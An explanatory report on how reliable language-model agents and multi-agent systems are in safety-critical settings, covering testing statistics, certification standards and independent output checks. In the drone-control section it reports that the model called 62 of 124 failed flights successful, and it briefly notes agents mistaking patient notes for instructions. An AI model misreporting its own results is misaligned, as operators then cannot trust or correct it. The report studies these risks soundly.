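# Reliability of language-model agents in safety-critical multi-agent systems, and the case for checking each agent's output independently

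## What are multi-agent systems of language models, and what makes one safety-critical?

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Engineers turn a model into an *agent* by running it in a loop with instructions, a memory and software tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. In a *multi-agent system*, several agents pass outputs to one another to do one job. The system is *safety-critical* if its failure can kill or injure people or do severe, irreversible damage. For decades, engineers have relied heavily on redundant components and independent checks in the safety-critical computers that run aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. How far these methods apply to multi-agent systems of language models is unsettled, and much of the dispute is about whether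 each agent's output needs to be checked by something that does not share the agent's faults.

### Agents and their arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent by four parts: a reasoning policy (typically a language model), a set of possible actions, an internal memory, and a decision function that maps the history so far to the next action. Each action is a *tool call*, meaning the choice of a tool, such as a web search or a database query, together with the values to hand to it. One turn of the loop runs as follows:

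- action = π(history)
- observation = E(action)
- new history = history + (action, observation)

Here π is the decision function and E is the environment that responds to the action. The history begins with the task description and grows every turn. When it exceeds the model's input limit, the software truncates it, so an agent that works for a long time can lose information.

The software around the model is called scaffolding. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from *workflows*, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls beforehand. In practice, a system can combine the two by running its agents in a fixed order while each agent chooses its own tool calls. A model that rereads and corrects its own answer is still a single agent under Kim and colleagues' definition, because all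 the decisions happen in one place.

Four arrangements come up again and again. The arrows show who receives whose output.

| Arrangement | Who receives whose output | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → B → C → D | The last agent |
| Central coordinator | Coordinator ⇄ A, coordinator ⇄ B, coordinator ⇄ C | The coordinator |
| Peer discussion | A ⇄ B, B ⇄ C, A ⇄ C | Agreement or a vote after the last round |
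| Panel of voters | A → count, B → count, C → count | The most common answer |

The coordinator is usually called the *orchestrator*. According to *InconLens* (2026), it breaks the user's request into intermediate goals, assigns subtasks to worker agents, monitors progress and decides whether to continue, revise the plan or stop. Orchestrated systems are among the most widely used. Their weak point is the orchestrator. Reid and colleagues observe that the workers generally cannot see the whole task, so a bad division of the work affects all of them.

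*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) includes simple versions of the other three. In its discussion format, every agent first answers alone, then sees all the other answers and may revise. In its panel, the agents answer separately and a plurality vote picks the final answer. In its chain, all the agents answer the same question, and each sees the answers of everyone before it. Many practical chains instead give each agent a different step, so each step is attempted only once. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists six recurring arrangements and notes that production systems typically combine two or three.

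Dividing a job among agents does not reliably improve the result. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with groups on matched computing budgets, across 260 configurations. Relative to a single agent, groups ranged from 80.8 per cent better on financial analysis, which splits naturally into parallel enquiries, to 70.0 per cent worse on a planning task whose steps depend on one another. Dividing a job can worsen the result partly because agents have to work from messages that compress what the sender had seen.

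### An invented hospital example

Consider an invented hospital that runs four agents in a chain. The record agent reads the patient's record and summarises it. The treatment agent proposes a drug, the dose agent computes the dose, and the order agent writes the order that goes to the pharmacy:

record → treatment → dose → order → pharmacy

Suppose the treatment agent proposes an antibiotic at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The patient's record lists a weight of 154 pounds, about 70 kilograms. The record agent drops the unit and passes on "weight: 154". The dose agent reads the number as kilograms and computes a dose of 770 milligrams instead of 350. The order agent then writes a well-formed order for more than twice the correct dose.

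These agents are safety-critical because of how people use them. The same four models would not be safety-critical if they were ordering stationery. A system that only gives advice can still be safety-critical. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of the safety standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 2022) lists decision-support tools "where erroneous results affect safety" as typical safety-related systems, alongside emergency shutdown systems and railway signalling. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats an operator who has to act for a safety function to work as part of the safety-related system, so a doctor who signs the hospital's orders would be one more component, with their own failure rate. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, warn that an agent may make up a patient's symptoms and then recommend unnecessary or dangerous treatment.

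### Proposals and prototypes

Whether a system advises or acts still matters, because this determines what can stop a wrong output from causing harm. Three projects from 2025 and 2026 fall at different points between advising and acting.

Drone control is the clearest case of an agent taking action. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, built a server that gives a language model 98 tools for flying small aircraft. The model's commands go to the autopilot without a person approving each one, although fixed software checks can block them. Most of the flights were simulated, and the real ones took place inside netted cages with a safety pilot holding a radio kill switch. A single model commands the aircraft, and swarms of agents are a stated goal for later. The model's reports to the operator described 62 of 124 failed flights as successful, a finding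 relevant to any system in which an agent reports on its own work.

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a system in which a manager agent proposes missions for a swarm of drones. The operator can send a plan back with new constraints. The plan is only advice until the operator explicitly confirms it, after which the drones receive their instructions and carry it out. The paper claims that this completely removes the risk of model-introduced errors during execution. That claim is too strong, because confirmation ensures only that the drones fly the approved plan, which may contain a mistake the operator overlooked.

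The aviation maintenance project is more modest. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2025) reported that the Lufthansa Group had presented its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model. Such an assistant gives advice, and EASA does not mention multiple agents. None of the three projects is therefore a group of agents acting without a person's approval where people could get hurt.

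### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, three words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of the error, and it is dormant until something activates it.

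In the hospital, the record agent's tendency to drop units is a fault. It can lie dormant for months on a ward that weighs its patients in kilograms. The first record in pounds activates it and produces an error, the bare figure 154 in the summary. If the resulting order for 770 milligrams reaches the pharmacy, the system has failed. If a check rejects the figure before then because the patient weighed 70 kilograms last week, the system has not failed, but the fault remains and could affect later patients.

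Whether a problem counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. From the dose agent's position, the record agent has already failed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept that a fault in a system may itself be the failure of one of its components. They also distinguish component failures from *system failures*, in which every part meets its requirements but the parts interact in a way nobody foresaw. For example, the treatment agent might state a daily amount, and the dose agent might take it as the amount for each of three daily injections. Both agents have followed their instructions, so testing either one alone would find nothing wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby class Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as either system failures or mixed cases, in which a component fault sets off a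 system failure.

Reliability and safety also do not always go together. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences. A train that stops whenever its signalling equipment fails is unreliable but fairly safe. The hospital cannot rely on stopping to keep patients safe, because a patient with a fast-moving infection may die if an order never arrives.

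### Reliability and the scale of safety targets

Developers of language models usually report average accuracy, the share of test questions that a model gets right. Reliability is a more demanding standard. IEC defines the related term *safety integrity* as the probability that a system performs its specified safety functions under all the stated conditions within a stated period. A system can have high average accuracy and still fall short on any part of that definition.

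A model's measured reliability depends on how its function is specified. In Ramos Silva and Burke's drone simulations, eight of eleven models passed at least 90 per cent of the routine missions on one autopilot. That scoring left out hold time, although the first mission required a hold of about ten seconds. When hold time was also scored, only one model reached 90 per cent.

An agent's reliability depends just as much on the conditions in which it is used. If 2 per cent of the hospital's test records give weights in pounds, a record agent that always drops the unit can still score 98 per cent, but it will be wrong every time on a ward where staff record weights in pounds.

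Repeated use also makes a failure more likely. An agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of handling a thousand independent requests without a failure. A past success on the same request is weaker evidence than it would be for conventional software, because models sample their outputs at random and can respond differently under identical conditions. When Ramos Silva and Burke repeated 17 flights that had passed, 14 passed again.

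According to HSE, the safety target for a system called upon no more than about once a year is a *probability of failure on demand*, while the target for one that works more often or continuously is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508 divides both scales into four safety integrity levels. The table takes its risk reductions from IEC and its failure bands from a chart by the instrument maker PR electronics.

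| Level | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

People rank near the bottom of this scale. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about once in ten demands, and once in a hundred at best. British inspectors currently consider one failure in 10,000 demands the best claim that can be justified for a single computer-based safety system in a nuclear plant, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023).

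Passenger aircraft are at the strict end of the range, with a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby derive this figure from the rule that no such failure should be expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type, which is between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes. The International Federation of Airworthiness reaches the same figure by dividing a target of one accident in ten million hours among roughly 100 conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

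Suppose the invented hospital writes 200 orders a day and gets one in a thousand wrong. That is a wrong order every five days. If one wrong order in a hundred did serious harm, a patient would be seriously harmed about every 500 days. Few hospitals would accept that record, though 99.9 per cent accuracy would look excellent in a benchmark table. The right target depends on how many copies of a system are in use, for what, and with what possible harm, so Bloomfield and Rushby call their own allocations of targets to AI systems speculative.

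### Verification, validation and three kinds of independence

Two kinds of check apply to such a system. ONR defines *verification* as ensuring that each phase of development meets the requirements set by the previous phase, and *validation* as testing the complete, integrated system against its functional, performance and interface requirements. For Bloomfield and Rushby, validation must instead show that the requirements themselves, if met, would make the system safe in its real surroundings. They add that verification, unlike validation, can in principle be perfectly accurate.

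The hospital example shows the difference. A calculator can verify the dose agent's output against the rule "5 milligrams times the weight received", and 5 × 154 is 770. The order passes this check but is still dangerous. To catch the error, someone has to ask whether the weight received is the patient's weight in kilograms, a requirement that nobody wrote down.

Safety engineers want such checks to be independent, a word with three senses that are easy to confuse.

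*Organisational* independence concerns who does the checking. ONR expects that people who took no part in specifying or designing a system will validate it, and that a team independent of the suppliers will examine the finished software. This independence can be partial. Ramos Silva and Burke had an automated process review their safety-critical code, and they acknowledge that the review was independent of the code's author but not of themselves.

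*Informational* independence concerns what the checker sees. A second dose agent that receives the same summary will also see "154", but one that opens the original record might find that the figure is in pounds.

The failures of two components, such as an agent and its checker, are *statistically* independent if knowing that one has failed on an input doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate failure probabilities. If each fails on one input in a hundred, both fail on one in ten thousand, compared with one in a hundred if they fail on exactly the same inputs.

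Neither of the first two kinds guarantees the third. Even if a separate company supplied the second dose agent and gave it the original record, both agents might still omit the unit for the same patient if both companies built on the same language model. Terms used in the research literature can add to the confusion. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, for example, labels its no-communication panel "IID" (independent and identically distributed). Agents that don't communicate can still make the same mistake, even though they can't copy it from one another.

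## Why are groups of language-model agents hard to certify?

An authority certifies a system by formally finding that the evidence shows it is safe enough for a stated use. The most direct evidence would be a long test without a failure, but the strictest safety targets would require tests longer than anyone can run. Makers of conventional safety-critical software therefore rely mainly on evidence about how they specified, built and checked it. Little such evidence is available for language models, and combining them into groups makes it even harder to gather.

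### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose that a system fails on each request with the same probability p and that its failures are independent. The chance that it handles n requests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible after n successes, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

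After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies the same rule to hours of continuous operation. The table applies the rule to the invented hospital, which writes 200 orders a day.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free orders needed | Time at 200 orders a day |
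|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 4 years |

Testing can support a moderate reliability target, provided that somebody can tell whether each order is right. Testing for the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take far too long to be practical, since it would require three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy.

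Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, the first failure would take 1.14 million years to appear with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000. They allowed an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. Agents that write drug orders are closer to this exception than to flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. A developer could run thousands of copies of the hospital's agents on simulated patients.

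However, the 3/n rule holds only under strict conditions. Ladkin requires the test inputs to follow the same distribution as the inputs the software receives in use. Each trial must start from a known state, or the software must behave as though it had no memory. Testers must also detect every failure, including any that another failure hides. In one assessment that Ladkin describes, the developer had assured the assessors that the software did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

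*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives a simpler example. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020.

### Can other evidence make up the difference?

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what anyone can know about such software before it enters service. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has this chance of running for another t hours:

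- P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, so an even chance of lasting another billion hours requires a billion hours of testing. This is less than the three billion hours above because an even chance is a weaker requirement than 95 per cent confidence.

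Software needs less testing if an observer already has good reason to trust it. Littlewood and Strigini examined possible reasons, including the record of the development method. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten projects that is about 92 per cent, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the new product misses its target.

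Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence would support somewhat stronger claims, but that these would still fall far short of the strictest targets.

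Having several separately written programs vote does not avoid the testing problem either. Butler and Finelli took three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together at some point in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. To find out, testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together. That rate has to be at least as low as the target for the whole system, so measuring it runs into the same testing problem. Butler and Finelli point out that if versions failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

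In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the basic message of their first paper, published eighteen years earlier. They clarified that the reliability anyone can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. The first paper had set no fixed limit, although other writers had cited it for one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand.

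They also noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the *oracle*, the means of telling a right output from a wrong one. This matters a great deal for language-model agents because a developer can easily generate a million simulated patients, but a person or program still has to determine the right order for each.

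### What certifiers accept instead of a long test

Civil aviation certifies software without assigning it a failure rate. Its main software standard is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. According to Daniels and Tudor, the standard gives no guidance on predicting failure rates because its drafters did not trust the available methods. The applicant instead shows that engineers specified, built and tested the software with a rigour that matches the harm it could do.

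*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the strictest certification level, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. Every system requirement must trace through two layers of software requirements to source code and test cases, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Code that no requirement explains counts against the applicant even if it works. Reviewers can therefore see from the design why each part is there. They can also repeat the tests, and because conventional software should give the same output for the same input and state, a passed test is evidence about later runs.

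The industrial standard IEC 61508 likewise recommends stricter practices at higher safety integrity levels. One annex describes how to assess existing software from its operating history, with a threshold of three billion failure-free hours at the top level. Ladkin considers the annex unhelpful as a guide. Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still could not agree on what following its practices proves about a finished system.

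Researchers still disagree about whether good practice is enough. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini judged that aviation's guidelines fell far short of providing the assurance needed. Daniels and Tudor replied that, in nearly 30 years, nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed to DO-178B or its successor and failed to implement its requirements correctly.

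That record is impressive but limited as evidence. It covers many different programs, and even the whole fleet accumulates hours slowly. If each of the 27,012 commercial jets then in service flew 3,000 hours a year, they would take about 37 years to reach three billion hours. The record also leaves out cases where software correctly implemented unsafe requirements, which Daniels and Tudor say happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Most importantly, the record comes from software whose engineers could trace each part to a requirement.

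### Where a language model breaks the method

Suppose the hospital requires the record agent to include a unit whenever it states a patient's weight. In a conventional program, an engineer could point to the lines of code that attach the unit. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can trace this requirement to a particular set of them. The hospital can put the rule in the agent's instructions, but the agent will follow it only with some probability.

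Zietsman proposes applying aviation's tests of completeness to an agent's instructions, because the instructions stay fixed while the model's outputs vary, and promotes a framework called PromptQ for doing so. Better instructions would help a reviewer understand what the agent is supposed to do, but they would not show that the agent follows them.

Reviewers also can no longer argue from the design that a system is safe. Engineers can prove properties of some neural networks mathematically, but *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, far fewer than a language model has.

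Repeating a test is also less informative. Because a model samples its words at random, an agent can pass a test and fail the same test an hour later. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs on one patient's record, testers would have to run that record 3,000 times without a failure. Developers can make the agent's answers more repeatable by having the model always choose the most probable word, but a small change in the wording of the record can still change them.

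The range of possible inputs is another obstacle. Most flight software reads numbers that fall within known limits and come from known sensors, whereas the record agent reads whatever doctors and nurses write. It is therefore hard to show that the agent's test inputs match the ones it will receive in use.

Even a small mismatch between past inputs and those at a new site can matter. Ladkin gives the example of software that enters a maintenance mode on a rare combination of inputs and then stops performing its normal function. If the operating history doesn't include that combination, it is a poor guide to how the software will behave at a site where the combination occurs. A sentence in a patient's notes could have a similar effect if the record agent mistakes it for an instruction.

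The model may also change without the hospital's knowledge, because many developers use models that run on the maker's servers, where the maker can alter them. Zietsman describes how DO-330, aviation's standard for qualifying software tools, handles such changes. A changed tool needs requalification, and an impact analysis determines which earlier evidence still holds. The hospital can hardly carry out that analysis without access to the model's weights.

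The statistical evidence has the same weakness. Daniels and Tudor say that the count of failure-free hours restarts after any change to the software unless the applicant can justify keeping it. If the maker replaced the model every four months, the hospital would never finish its 150-day test. A contract that fixes the version would help only until the maker withdrew that version.

### What a group adds

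In a group, each agent's input includes messages from other agents, so its behavior depends on the history of the exchange. If four agents each send one message per round, three rounds produce twelve messages. Even if each message could take only ten meaningfully different forms, there would be 10¹² possible histories.

Ladkin describes a similar problem with operating systems, whose behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since start-up. The whole sequence of inputs from start-up to shutdown therefore counts as one trial, and the same sequence hardly ever occurs twice. Ladkin concludes that establishing an operating system's reliability this way "looks close to infeasible".

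Resetting the software to a fixed starting state after each task partly solves this problem, because each task can then count as a separate trial. The hospital could wipe all four agents' memories after every order, treat the chain as a single black box and apply the 3/n rule to whole orders. It would not have to list the histories inside the box, because a representative sample of orders would also produce a representative sample of histories. Agents that carry notes from one patient to the next would lose this advantage.

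The hospital would have to test the whole chain, because it cannot safely combine evidence about the separate agents. Engineers often calculate the reliability of electronic equipment from the reliability of its components. According to Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation*, accurate calculation is practical only if few components interact and a simple model can describe how their failures interact.

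Even if each of the four agents fails on only one order in a thousand, the system may get more than four orders in a thousand wrong. Adding the agents' failure rates leaves out system failures, such as when one agent writes the total daily dose and the next reads it as one of three doses to give that day. The total also holds only if each agent keeps receiving the kind of input it received in its tests.

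Replacing one model can break that assumption. Suppose the old record agent wrote "70 kg" and a better one writes "154 lb (70 kg)". The dose agent hasn't changed, but it was never tested on this format and may read the weight as 154 kg. Improving one agent can cause another to fail, and test results for the old group no longer apply to the new one.

Groups built on several models will also change more often. If the four agents used four different models and each maker issued three updates a year, the group would change about once a month. The hospital would write about 6,000 orders between changes. Even if every order were correct, that would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 2,000.

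Agents can also mask one another's failures. If the record agent omits a unit and the treatment agent restores it, the log of finished orders doesn't show the error, and the treatment agent may miss the same error next time.

### The rules in late 2026

Regulators and standards bodies are writing new rules for AI, but as of early December 2026, no aviation rule in force covers how to certify a group of language-model agents.

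EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, responds to the European Union's AI Act. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. It covers AI that assists people or works with them as a team, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It is limited to systems that learn from labelled examples or find patterns in unlabelled data, and EASA left generative AI, which includes language models, for a later extension. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the regulations for particular fields of aviation.

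EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also explores "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the concept paper's opening chapters, reports that the concept paper explicitly covers language models but allows off-the-shelf models only within strict limits on how critical their task may be. The concept paper is not binding.

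According to the essay, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system. The applicant precisely describes the conditions the system can handle, called its *operational domain*, and shows that it performs well within them, rather than tracing each output to a requirement. The concept paper also introduces the "AI constituent", a unit that engineers can treat as one ordinary part, though it may contain a whole cluster of components. An applicant could presumably put several agents inside one such unit, but the harder question of how to assess what the agents pass to one another would remain. EASA's announcement does not mention groups of agents.

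The aviation industry's own standard for machine learning is still a draft. EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, is preparing it as ED-324, and the American counterpart is ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for companion reports on reinforcement learning and on use cases. The standard's title refers to machine learning in general, and none of the listed titles mentions language models or groups of agents.

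Outside aviation, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, in 2024. It describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. One arrangement it covers is using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls.

ISO/IEC is preparing a more formal specification, TS 22440. On 11 April 2026, it closed comments on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples of application. Both documents address AI systems in general rather than language-model agents, so an applicant who wanted to use a group of agents would have no agreed list of evidence to produce.

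### Checking the output instead of qualifying the tool

EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes a principle that could reduce the burden for AI-based tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on the outputs without such verification, the tool needs qualification at a level that matches the risk. The idea was already in DO-178C, under which a tool that replaces a required step needs qualification only if nobody verifies its output.

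Relying on a check of the agents' outputs appeals to applicants because they can concentrate on the check. If they relied on the agents themselves, they would have to supply evidence about learned weights, random outputs and a group that may change every month.

For example, the hospital could write a short conventional program that reads the patient's weight and its unit from the original record, recalculates the dose and blocks any order that differs. Engineers could trace that program to its requirements, review its design and repeat its tests. The hospital could replace all four agents without losing the evidence about the program, as long as orders still reached it in the same format.

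In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommended isolating safety-critical functions in separate, simple subsystems and making safety monitors as independent as possible of the main control system. They also suggested designing the surroundings so that no single piece of software has to be ultra-reliable. Their example was Britain's nuclear limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers towards separate safety mechanisms. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby later turned part of this reasoning into a theorem about two-channel systems.

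The principle applies only when the verification is full as well as independent. The hospital's program would catch the 770-milligram order, but it could not check whether an antibiotic was the right treatment. For that, the hospital would still need evidence about the treatment agent, or a doctor who read the record and reached a separate decision. That doctor would be doing much of the work the agents were supposed to save. A second agent built on the same model would be cheaper, but it might well make the same mistakes.

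EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. Its paper is a contribution to discussion, not a regulation. The principle covers tools that organisations use, so it is unclear how far it would extend to agents that act directly on an aircraft or a patient.

### Certifying the model by statistics

Levy and Perl argue for certifying the model itself. They object that the main AI laws and frameworks require safety without saying what failure rate is acceptable or how to measure it. In their scheme, a public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations that the system must tolerate. The developer then estimates the failure probability with two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, as follows:

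1. Draw a random sample of inputs that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many small random changes to each input, within the permitted range.
3. Record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time.
4. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and transform them if they do not.
5. Use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would cross a set threshold.
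6. Average the results over all the inputs and add a margin of error.

This procedure does not require access to the model's weights. A developer can repeat it automatically after every update, which would considerably ease the problem of models that change.

The measured results are promising for fairly high failure rates. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for exact calculation, the estimates came within 1 per cent of the true probabilities and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test of language models with random typing errors, one estimate was that 94.44 per cent of the altered inputs would cause no failure; the true figure was 94.61 per cent. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small compared with a failure rate of 5 per cent, but far too large to distinguish one failure in a thousand from one in a billion.

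Levy and Perl nevertheless set a target of one failure in a billion hours in their main example, an automatic emergency braking system. The example describes the procedure but gives no measured failure rate. They propose calculating the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can differ from the true average. At 99 per cent confidence, the margin of error for n samples is √(ln 100 / 2n), even if no sample fails. The table compares the resulting sample sizes with those for a plain count of failure-free trials.

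| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free trials, plain count | Samples, Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Collecting the last number of samples would take about 73,000 years at a million samples a second. The task would be even harder if the braking system examined ten images a second and any wrong answer counted as a failure, because one failure in a billion hours would then mean about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ failures per image. A hospital that accepts one failure in 10,000 orders could feasibly count failures directly, which would take far fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality requires.

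A bell curve fitted to the scores can be used to estimate the probability of events too rare to observe, but the estimate depends on the assumption that the scores still follow the curve beyond the observed range. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, whereas the most extreme of a thousand samples typically lies only a little beyond three.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption often fails when they add random typing errors to a language model's input, and that the method then gives no formal guarantee. They suggest changing the permitted variations, such as by substituting words of similar meaning, for which the scores usually do fit the curve. But real patient records contain typing errors, which a certificate for word substitutions would not cover.

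The method also suits a network that chooses among fixed categories better than an agent that writes messages and calls tools, because an agent has no short list of wrong answers to score. The certificate applies only to inputs within the tested range. Levy and Perl propose a runtime monitor, separate software that would detect when conditions move outside that range and switch the system to a safe fallback.

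## How reliable are agents when conditions change?

Language-model agents usually do worse when conditions differ from those of their tests (*distribution shift*), and they often fail to notice the difference. Xu, Han and colleagues found in *AgentPerturb* (2026) that everyday disturbances, such as a missing detail or a misleading tool description, lowered ten models' average scores by about a fifth on one set of tasks and a quarter on another.

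Changing conditions also limit how long test results stay valid. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability expires when an agent's model, its tools or the documents it consults change. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

### Four dimensions of reliability

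*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, steps and costs over five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions vary? | Accuracy under a disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
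| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | The agent's own confidence rating after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity) |

The formula for consistent outcomes starts from the probability p that an agent solves a given task. The variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score for that task:

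- outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent that solves a task 8 times in 10 scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, on that task. It would score 0 if it solved the task 5 times in 10, and 1 if it always solved it or always failed. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

Two equally accurate agents can therefore have different scores. Suppose each is 80 per cent accurate on 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 80 and fails the same 20, so it scores 1. The second solves every task 8 times in 10, so it scores 0.36. Engineers can make the first agent safer by identifying the 20 tasks it fails and not assigning them to it. They cannot do this with the second agent, which can fail any task and has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of solving the same task five times in a row.

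Five runs give only a rough estimate of consistency. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2 because the observed success rate differs from one half by chance. An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation, so consistency figures quoted from it may be wrong.

Averages can mislead. An agent that commits the most severe kind of violation in 2 per cent of its tasks still gets a safety score of 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions.

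### Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The researchers excluded 24 other airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

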